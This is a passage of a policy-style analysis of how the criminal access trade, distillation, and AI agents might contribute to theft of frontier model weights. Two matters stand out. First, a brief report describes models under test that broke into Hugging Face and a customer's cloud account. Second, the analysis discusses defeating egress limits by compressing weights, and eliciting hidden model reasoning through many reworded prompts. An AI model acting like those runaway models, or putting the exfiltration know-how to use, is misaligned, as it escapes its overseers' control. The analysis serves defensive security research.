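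In a related market, sellers offer "hacker AI" that supposedly has no safeguards. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which examined the leaked source code of one such service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The service used an open-weight Mistral model instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. It mostly summarised public articles about cybersecurity and lacked the advertised ability to generate new viruses.

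The small number of paying customers suggests modest demand, though a bad product would drive customers away even if demand were high. The case also shows how easily someone can sell one model under another's name, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to buy stolen weights.

### Extortion over a company's AI models

The clearest recent example of criminals treating AI models as something to steal and threaten to publish is the extortion group FulcrumSec's attack on the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk in June 2026. The group demanded $25 million and later published two collections of data. Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers, describes the second as a claimed release of 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images of cells.

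Novo Nordisk has confirmed much less:

| Subject | FulcrumSec's claim | Novo Nordisk's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Secrets left in the code of two company websites | Attackers entered a limited number of internal systems; no confirmation of how |
| Stolen data | About 1.3 terabytes, including source code, drug compounds and manufacturing information | Attackers copied some non-public data, including data about participants in clinical trials |
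| AI models | 30 models and 70 datasets | No confirmation |
| Interest from buyers | "A good deal" of interest from Chinese buyers | No confirmation |

The group probably has some real files, because the company admits that attackers copied data. The number of models and their value are less certain. Thirty models could include old experiments or slightly modified versions of models that anyone can download.

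Even if all 30 models are genuine, they are much smaller than a frontier model. FulcrumSec says the second release is about 1.05 terabytes. Excluding the images, the models and datasets take up roughly 0.55 terabytes, so the models can't average more than about 18 gigabytes each. RAND described frontier models as reaching terabytes. The Novo Nordisk models presumably also do narrow jobs, such as analysing pictures of cells, which makes them valuable to another drug company but almost useless to an ordinary criminal.

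FulcrumSec says it turned down the Chinese buyers because it would rather make the data public than sell one Chinese laboratory a ten-year shortcut in its research. There are good reasons to doubt this. A group that had just demanded $25 million would probably have accepted a serious offer. The story also lets FulcrumSec present a failed extortion as a principled decision and warn future victims that someone else might pay if they refuse.

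The release shows that stolen models can become public even if nobody pays for them. An extortionist who isn't paid still has a reason to publish, because doing so makes his threats credible to the next victim. Weights stolen from a frontier developer could end up online for the same reason.

### Who would buy stolen frontier weights?

A government is the most plausible buyer, because it has the money and could use an unreleased model in its own research. But the seller would have to show that the weights were real.

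He could let the buyer ask the model questions, but a fraudster with a stolen key could secretly forward them to the developer's servers and return genuine answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of doing something similar to its customers, by forwarding almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days while they thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. This trick would be harder with an unreleased model, because the fraudster would need access to it.

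The buyer could ask to inspect the weights file, but once he had the whole file he would no longer need to pay for it. Escrow, which solves this problem for logins, works badly here because the forum administrator could keep a copy. The seller could also sell the same weights to someone else, and the buyer could not stop him. A government with capable hackers might prefer to steal the weights itself.

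A rival company would have to let other people use the model to earn money from it, and the original developer might then recognise it. Banerjee suggests that the developer could train the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected. A thief who didn't know the phrase would find it hard to confirm that the response had been removed. A company that used the weights only for internal research would be less likely to be discovered, but would earn less from them. Courts and sanctions would also threaten a company with customers abroad more than they would an intelligence agency.

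The developer is in some ways an ideal customer. It knows what the weights are worth and can check a small sample against its own copy, so the extortionist wouldn't need to hand over the whole file as proof. But the developer couldn't confirm that the extortionist had kept a promise to delete every copy, and the extortionist could return a year later with the same demand. A developer might still pay if it thought a few months' delay would make the model much less valuable or less dangerous to release.

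That leaves criminals who want a model without safeguards. The cost of running one is substantial, though not impossible for an organised group. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the thief rents AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. He would need 13 chips just to hold the weights, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. At $3 an hour per chip, that comes to about $35,000 a month. At Jet Night's price of $60, he would need 584 subscribers to cover the cost, which is fewer than Poison Claude had. (Sixteen chips might not answer that many heavy users very quickly.)

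The main difficulty in selling a stolen model is competition. A reseller with stolen keys pays nothing for chips and can offer each new model as soon as the developer releases it, while the thief's copy gets older. Banerjee also expects that a developer whose unreleased model had been stolen would release its best model and undercut the thief. Criminals who mainly want to avoid safeguards can adapt an open-weight model legally and for free. The Russian study estimates that such models perform about as well as closed systems on cyber tasks.

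Still, if the best closed models became much better at hacking than any open-weight model, a copy of the weights without safeguards could be worth a lot to an extortion crew, which could use it privately without needing subscribers. A stolen key leaves the safeguards in place, and for the strongest models these seem to make a difference. Anthropic found malicious hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none using the more capable Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter protections against cyber misuse.

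Some thieves might steal a model to publish it rather than sell it. Banerjee considers whether activists who believe in open-source software would do this. He thinks a government would be unlikely to, because revealing the theft would damage its relations with the United States.

### Why a rival might prefer distillation

A rival developer can get part of what it wants through distillation, without stealing weights. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this in February 2026 and seven in September: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu. It gave figures for five of the seven.

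| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. The periods differ too much to rank the companies by effort, but the Alibaba campaign was clearly very large, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, a lot for one person but not very unusual for a company running automated software.

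The companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services open thousands of accounts with false names and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from real businesses. They spread their customers' requests across these accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

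This connects distillation to ordinary crime. An infostealer's operator might steal a programmer's key and pass it to a proxy service, which a rival AI developer then uses to help train its next model. The thief would not need to know anything about AI research, and the programmer's employer would see only an unusually large bill.

The most valuable material is the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning to make copying harder. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full version, and that one company tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests to see which would reveal it. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

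Distillation is also cheap. If an average exchange costs 10 cents at the official price, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million, or $3 million with an 80 per cent discount from a reseller. Both are far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for developing a leading model. The rival would also have to pay for its own model and the chips to train it.

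A distiller can also switch quickly to copying a better model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the older model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

The accusations come mainly from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. According to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026), American cybersecurity and intelligence agencies also say that six Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek copying large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface in 2024. The evidence that large-scale distillation happened is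 fairly strong, but it is much harder to tell from outside how much it improved the Chinese models.

### What resellers learn from their customers

Some developers collect other people's conversations with a model instead of sending it questions themselves. Proxy services often save their customers' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts to developers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and believes MiniMax did this to collect training data.

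This may help explain why some resellers charge so little. A customer who pays $60 a month also supplies questions and answers that the reseller can sell again.

The transcripts can also contain secrets. One of the user requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude exposed working logins for a Russian government database, and a Moonshot user revealed logins from several major Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone misused them, but an access broker would want logins like these.

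*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each with a unique web address and a planted login. Outsiders later visited some of the addresses and used some of the logins. Dragos found evidence that some AI providers had been broken into, and that companies offering models through online marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without permission. An engineer who pastes a password into a cheap AI service may therefore be giving a stranger access to the company's systems.

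### What distillation can't copy

Distillation doesn't reproduce a whole model, but it can transfer dangerous skills, and it doesn't transfer the model's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments found that a student model can gain biological or hacking skills from a frontier teacher even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Strong safeguards can make distillation harder. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

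A rival also can't distill a model without being able to query it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Companies that used thousands of false accounts to reach Opus apparently found none that would reach Mythos. Anyone trying to copy such a model would need a way into a trusted customer, a supplier or the developer.

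## Could a bought foothold lead to a frontier model's weights?

Someone who buys a login to an AI developer or one of its suppliers still has most of the work ahead. The path from that login to a copy of the weights has four stages:

1. Foothold: the thief gets working access to one account, device or server.
2. Reach: he gets from there to the systems that store or run the model.
3. Permission: he gets those systems to let him read the weights, which is more than sending the model questions.
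4. Exfiltration: he copies the weights out before anyone stops him.

The stages are worth separating because access brokers mostly sell only the foothold, though real break-ins can combine or skip stages. A research engineer's laptop may give a thief both foothold and reach, and someone who finds a forgotten backup may not need permission.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, divides the problem similarly. It considers six routes of attack. Four (employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks and cloud services) give a thief initial access. The fifth, turning limited access into greater access, roughly covers reach and permission, and the sixth is exfiltration.

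### What stands in the way after the foothold

In the invented pump manufacturer case, the affiliate could work his way from the bookkeeper's account to the company's files. A frontier developer can make it much harder to get from an employee's account to the weights by keeping them on a few separate servers that most employees' accounts can't connect to. A thief with a supplier's login starts even further away, because he must first find a connection between the supplier and the developer.

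When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, it told them to count an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. Many of the logins that brokers sell would fail this test.

RAND cites two cases in which attackers went through a minor supplier to reach a much larger organization's very sensitive data. In one, attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor for the American retailer Target and used its access to get to customers' data. In the other, hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of records from background checks on government employees. Unlike a frontier model's weights, though, the data in these cases was not a single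 huge file that hardly anyone needs to read.

Permission to access the weights is harder to get if no employee can grant it alone. At Anthropic, employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar aim at Google DeepMind of limiting how many people can access the weights on their own. Researchers would do their ordinary work through software that uses the weights without exposing them. Under either arrangement, a stolen password is not enough to get the weights, even a senior engineer's.

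Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access to them fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Extra copies can undo these precautions. RAND warns that training may leave old versions of a model behind, or that a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it. A thief who finds an unguarded copy can bypass the approval system. Large companies do lose track of data on this scale. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential files because an access token gave wider permissions than intended.

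Some of the strongest barriers are also unfinished, including the confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware that Gekker and colleagues list as priorities. An estimate of how hard the later stages are today may therefore understate how hard they will be in a few years, or overstate how hard they are at a developer that has put off this work.

### What brokers sell and what they don't

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking a company that could contribute to the theft of weights, in nine categories. It compiled them from published sources and interviews, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority. The last column below is a rough judgement based on what is publicly known about the access trade, and does not come from RAND.

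| Category | Vectors | Examples | Vectors that brokers commonly supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known or unknown software flaws | 2 |
| Compromising existing logins | 4 | Deceiving employees, guessing passwords | 4 |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Broken encryption, hidden backdoors | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies | 2 |
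| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in AI software, distillation | 0 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reaching isolated computers | 0 |
| Physical access | 7 | Theft of devices, armed break-in | 0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers that hold data or provide services | 2 |
| Influencing people | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting an employee | 0 |

By this count, brokers commonly supply about ten of the 38 vectors, and almost all of those give a thief a foothold. Brokers are unlikely to offer the signature of the second employee who must approve a request, or a way through specialised hardware.

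A category with more attack routes isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a thief needs only one route that works. A good stolen login may be more useful than all seven kinds of physical access. RAND makes the related point that defenders can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another.

The access brokers advertise also looks like the beginning of an attack. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), remote control of Windows computers made up 21.2 per cent of listings, and VPN access, a private connection into a company's network, made up another 12.8 per cent. Both are ordinary ways for employees to work from home.

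Some purchases provide more than a foothold, because most listings also include some user privileges. Raj Samani, chief scientist at Rapid7, says that much of the "heavy lifting" is over by the time a buyer logs in. That is true for an extortionist attacking an ordinary company, who may need only a domain administrator's login, but less true for someone trying to steal weights. If the developer has separated its office network from the model's servers and requires two people to approve access, even a domain administrator may be unable to connect to those servers or access the weights alone.

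RAND mentions that bought passwords can also help a thief who already has a foothold in a network. People reuse passwords, so the thief can try an employee's old, leaked password on a more sensitive system. A second proof of identity usually stops this, but a neglected system may not require one.

### How much does a bought foothold improve the odds?

The chances in this example are invented. They show how the stages combine and say nothing about how secure any real developer is.

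Suppose a thief working alone has a 0.05 chance of getting a foothold, and then a 0.1 chance of passing each of the three remaining stages. His overall chance of stealing the weights is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If he buys a working foothold instead, the first number becomes 1 and his overall chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

Buying a foothold makes the thief twenty times as likely to succeed, but he would still fail 999 times out of 1,000. The trade looks more worrying if many people try. If thieves made 100 independent attempts with bought footholds, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent without them. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation and understate the risk when many attackers try.

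Real attempts are not independent, however, because most of them would run into the same barriers. A developer's outbound limits may stop all 100 thieves, or several thieves may find the same serious flaw in those limits. In the extreme case, where all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of a theft stays at 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single attempt.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has a hidden weakness that gives each attempt a 1 in 100 chance of success, and that without it no attempt can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from about 9.5 per cent to 6.3 per cent.

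Both sides also learn from failed attempts. A developer that catches one intruder can reset passwords, warn its suppliers and look for others, which makes the next attempt harder. But a thief who fails may have learned how the network is organised and can use or sell that knowledge. The extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days had only one person's skills, so those attacks are a poor approximation of attempts by thirty independent thieves.

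The example also assumes that a bought foothold is as useful as one the thief would have chosen. If he could only buy a supplier's login, his chance of getting from there to the model's servers might be 0.01 instead of 0.1. His overall chance would then be 1 in 10,000, only twice what it would be without a bought login.

Most importantly, the value of a purchase depends on how easily the thief could have got in without it. The purchase divides his overall odds by his own chance of getting a foothold, so it can't help much if that chance was already close to 1. Here are three invented attackers:

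| Attacker | Own chance of a foothold | Chance at each later stage | Overall chance without a purchase | Overall chance with a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Skilled criminal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Capable state | 0.9 | 0.3 | About 1 in 41 | About 1 in 37 |

Buying access improves the novice's odds a hundredfold, but the novice is still almost certain to fail. It improves the state's odds by only about a tenth, but this adds 0.27 percentage points to the risk, nearly three times as much as the novice's purchase adds. If the state's own chance of getting in were 0.99, its purchase would add only 0.027 points. A developer worried about states therefore can't dismiss the trade in access just because states have other ways in. It would need to know how reliable those other ways are.

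### How long would copying the weights take?

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of how hard exfiltration is, which it can't do for the other stages. A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if the developer stores each in one byte. Copying them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

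Outbound limits, also called egress limits, restrict how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. They can protect the weights even after earlier barriers have failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network, however they got in.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls the company's first limits on outbound traffic preliminary. Anthropic hopes eventually to make them so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had taken over much of its systems. The work also required engineers to find out how data was leaving those systems, which already makes unusual traffic easier to recognise and block.

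A slow transfer also gives defenders more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that defenders have the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day. If the copying takes *T* days, his chance of finishing undetected is then (1 − *p*) raised to the power *T*. The paper sets *p* at 0.1 per cent for a careful thief. The table uses an invented figure of 1 per cent.

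| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing undetected at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, one byte per number | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 39 per cent |
| The whole model, half a byte per number | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 63 per cent |
| A quarter of the model, half a byte per number | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 89 per cent |

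The result depends heavily on how good the monitoring is. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, the thief copying the whole terabyte would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing, but the one copying 125 gigabytes would still succeed more than half the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for the fact that a thief who sends more data each day may be easier to spot.

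### What can defeat this estimate?

The table includes smaller files because a thief may not need the full-size file. RAND notes that models work reasonably well with half a byte per number, and that stealing perhaps a quarter of some models might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Many models consist of partly separate sections called "experts", so an incomplete copy may still be useful. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size.

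Brown and colleagues think the difference could be greater still. A company that compresses a model for everyday use needs it to run quickly afterwards. A thief can accept more damage to the copy if he can repair it later with more training. The researchers estimate that compressing a model by a factor of 16 to 100 could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

Their experiments support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. They compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per number to 1.15, making it roughly 14 times smaller. After repair, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. Compressing a trillion-parameter model already stored at 8 bits per number to the same 1.15 bits would shrink the file by a factor of about seven and cut the 93 days to 13.

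A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per number, although the researchers gave it much less repair training. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, and they think one with 70 billion parameters might shrink by a factor of 160. But for that model they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test whether it still worked. The trillion-parameter model in the calculation is more than a hundred times larger than either model they tested fully.

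Developers can't easily prevent compression. When the researchers trained a model to resist it, the cost of compressing the weights rose by only 3 to 10 per cent.

Another problem is that the service has to send data to its customers. Brown and colleagues suppose that a popular service has 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text. That comes to about 3 terabytes a day before compression, or three times the size of the example model. The average speed would be about 278 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second on the whole service would be far too low. Images, speech and video need far more data than text.

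Limits can be much tighter where a developer's own researchers work with the weights. RAND gives the example of a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a terabyte at that rate would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month. A thief who controlled 50 such accounts would need 20 months to copy the terabyte, or two and a half months to copy the 125-gigabyte version.

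This difference may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about outbound limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a possible compromise. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress the model's answers and then lower the limit. The most capable model could also send short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer.

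Outbound limits don't stop an insider from carrying away a storage device or protect a copy kept outside the restricted area. Developers must also be able to move the full weights when they open a new data centre, so there has to be an authorised way to exceed the limit, which a thief could misuse to avoid the 93-day wait.

Outbound limits do little to protect smaller files. At 1 megabit a second, copying out a model of 8 billion parameters at one byte each would take about 18 hours, and 10 megabytes of research notes would take 80 seconds. RAND warns that outbound limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. A foothold already brings a thief much closer to stealing research notes than to stealing a frontier model's weights.

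### Why the trade might matter

The first reason to take the trade seriously is that infostealers infect people indiscriminately, so they will sometimes catch an employee of an AI developer or a supplier. Low prices are good evidence of this. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports that on Genesis Market, a shop that sold access to infected people's online accounts, 91 per cent of prices were between $1 and $20, with a median of $5. The median on another site, Database Market, was $7. Sellers who charge so little are probably not choosing their victims with much care. Both sets of prices are several years old, but the $10 packages on Russian Market suggest that the business still works in much the same way.

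The next premise is that a broker may undercharge for access to a small supplier because he bases his price on revenue, not on what the supplier's staff can reach. Rapid7's second study, which covered five forums, put the average revenue that brokers claimed for their victims at $3.242 billion. This doesn't show that small firms are rare in the market, because a few very large firms can inflate the average. The bargain for a buyer interested in AI is an inference from evidence of how brokers set prices. No public case shows a broker selling an AI supplier's login at a discount because he overlooked what the firm did.

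The last premise is that a buyer can wait until a login to any one of a developer's many suppliers goes on sale. Suppose a developer has 200 suppliers, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any year that a login to its network will go on sale. The chance that at least one will appear within a year is about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation treats the suppliers as independent, though those that use the same software may all become vulnerable at once. But the example shows how a low risk at each supplier can add up to a high risk for the developer.

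There is only indirect evidence that buyers would wait for access to an AI supplier. Spies often stay in networks for months, and some have searched through computers that criminals had infected to find useful ones. Nobody has publicly documented a buyer who watches criminal forums for such access.

### Why it might matter very little

Sceptics can reply that thieves have other ways to get a foothold. Instead of buying a login, a government can send deceptive emails or buy a previously unknown software flaw, which RAND says costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. That is far more than most logins cost, but small compared with the value of a frontier model. Rapid7 also reports that most intrusions in 2025 began with preventable weaknesses rather than new flaws, so a thief often doesn't need one to get into an ordinary company.

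Criminals have sold cheap logins for years, but no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. If getting a foothold were the main obstacle, such a theft would probably have come to light by now. The group that used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment is not known to have got near the weights. This evidence supports the sceptics' view that the main obstacles are reaching the weights, getting permission to access them and exfiltrating them. It isn't conclusive, because few thieves may have tried, or a spy may have succeeded and kept it secret.

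They can also argue that access on sale doesn't last, because an employee changes a password or the company finds the intruder. Some brokers also pass access straight to a regular partner, so an outsider who waits for the best access may never get to bid on it.

It is less clear how quickly logins in ordinary listings stop working. The 22-second figure is for hand-overs between partners, not for how long a password sold on a forum keeps working. A study could test how many advertised logins still work after a day, a week and a month, but buying or trying them would raise legal problems. In any case, a buyer who has waited a year for the right login may have to use it within days.

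Finally, the sceptics argue that sellers often don't know what they have. This is well supported, since infostealers collect passwords in bulk. A buyer looking for an AI supplier may never recognise it in a listing that describes it only as a small American technology firm.

But the seller's ignorance also keeps the price low, and it is a much smaller obstacle in shops like Russian Market, where buyers can search by web domain themselves.

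Overall, the evidence suggests that getting into a network is not the main obstacle for a capable state. It may be for criminals, but they also have fewer skills and less money for the later stages. The access trade most clearly makes attempts cheaper and lets more of them start in suppliers' networks. The added danger depends mostly on how many thieves the later barriers stop, and outsiders have almost no data on this.

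Developers could collect some data on how often a foothold leads to the weights. RAND recommends giving outside testers an employee's login to see what an insider could do. The testers start with access, as the buyer of a foothold would, so the test measures how far an intruder could get from there. Anthropic says it has used simulated attacks to find weaknesses in its protections, but it gives no figures for how often the testers reached the weights.

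## How do AI agents change the trade in access?

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task step by step with little supervision. In 2026, criminals used agents to break into companies and collect large numbers of passwords and keys. Brokers might benefit from having more to sell, or they might lose customers, because a buyer with an agent could break in without help. The evidence so far slightly favours the first outcome, but nobody has published the sales data that would settle the question.

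### What criminals did with agents in 2026

The largest theft of passwords and keys among the cases below took place in November. An unidentified criminal exploited a year-old flaw in software that runs many websites, in a campaign that the security company CloudSEK named React2Keys. He took more than 50,000 secrets from over 19,000 servers between 9 and 19 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), a summary of CloudSEK's findings. That is about 1,900 servers a day. The servers belonged to at least 400 organisations in dozens of countries, and he did not single out any industry.

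The attacker's software ranked the stolen secrets by value and tested whether they worked. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) adds that he stockpiled the valuable ones. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the campaign cost him little because the victims paid for most of it. He used stolen cloud accounts to search for more servers, and stolen AI logins to run models at the account holders' expense.

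It is less clear how much of this required AI. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* calls the operation "fully automated", while ThreatRoundup describes it as largely automated and AI-assisted. Criminals have long used simple programs to try one known flaw on thousands of servers, so AI probably helped more with writing the tools and deciding what to do with each stolen key.

Agents had a clearer role in a case that Google reported in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal, apparently after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used a coding chatbot and some written instructions to set up a team of agents. The agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours and fixed technical problems without his help. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents also helped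 with the initial break-in.

Two other cases involved company websites. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Gambit Security found that open-source agents had broken into 27 companies and stolen 600,000 credit card records. The agents also installed skimmers, programs that copy customers' card details, on shopping sites. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The AI use cost about $50 per attack, or about $5,000 for 100 attacks.

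Anthropic's September report covers both the use of agents in attacks and the theft of AI access. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) says that Anthropic disrupted activity linked to affiliates of ShinyHunters, the extortion collective. These affiliates stole their access instead of buying it, then used one of the AI keys they had stolen to access a model. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, describes an attack in the same report in which agents did nearly all the work of taking data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider.

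*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes Google's November report of an intrusion in which no human took part at any stage. The hackers' system watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed the fix. Judging by the stolen data, the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites, not AI companies. Google's previous report, which covered the second quarter, had found no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

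Agents have also broken into companies without a criminal directing them. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face and a customer's account at the cloud company Modal.

These are mostly attacks that succeeded, and security and AI companies chose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no overall figures for misuse. There is some evidence of how often such attempts fail. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

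### What people still do

In most of these cases, a person chose the tools and gave the instructions, and the agents did the repetitive work. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that what now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones is "orchestration", meaning how well they organise models and tools into a working operation, rather than technical skill.

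This skill is easier to share than the ability to find flaws, because one person can publish working tools for everyone else. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that criminals and suspected Chinese spies have used open-source programs designed for security testers. The FBI issued an alert in November about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, technology companies and others.

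### More access than one criminal can use

Agents can collect access faster than their operator can exploit it, which gives him a reason to sell. ZeroFox counted about 370 public listings for network access in the first quarter of 2026. The React2Keys criminal reached at least 400 organisations in about ten days. (The two figures are not equivalent, because a key from a web server is often less useful than a login to an office network.)

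Suppose an extortion crew can handle only four victims a month, because for each one it has to find valuable files, threaten the company and negotiate. If it had stolen keys to 400 organisations, it would need more than eight years to extort them all. Most of the keys would stop working long before then, so the crew would earn more by selling the ones it couldn't use.

TeamPCP, the group that stole Mistral's code, shows how a thief with more logins than it can use can make money from them. It contaminates software packages that programmers install, then collects logins from their computers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant's figures also suggest that specialisation is still profitable, since the share of ransomware attacks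 that began with another group's break-in doubled in 2025, when criminals were already using AI.

AI can also make an ordinary stolen password more valuable. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which they had almost certainly found with AI. The flaw let an intruder bypass two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems, but only with a valid username and password. Using it widely would therefore have required many logins, which brokers and infostealer shops sell.

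### Reasons to skip the broker

Price is one reason an attacker might use an AI agent instead of buying access from a broker. ZeroFox puts the cheapest kind of remote login at $100 to $2,000, so a $50 attack by an agent would cost less. But an agent may fail, while a broker sells access that already works. If one attack in ten succeeded, each successful break-in would cost $500. Breaking into a company's website also doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to its office network.

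Someone who breaks in with his own AI agent instead of buying access may benefit more from not having to trust anyone than from the money he saves. He needs no escrow, and no seller can cheat him or report him to the police. An intelligence officer also avoids showing a broker which companies interest his government.

Agents may also replace the skills that affiliates used to buy. According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's September report, AI has removed the skill advantage that government hackers had over lone criminals. An affiliate who once needed a broker because he couldn't break into a network himself might now be able to do it with an open-source agent. In the Gambit case, whoever ran the agents went directly from breaking in to stealing card details, without needing a broker.

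An AI agent that looks for common weaknesses, like a broker who exploits firewall flaws, can get into only those companies that happen to be vulnerable. Markovic says current tools can find and exploit simple flaws. An attacker who wants to get into a particular, well-defended company may still do better with an employee's password, and stolen passwords remain one of the main ways in.

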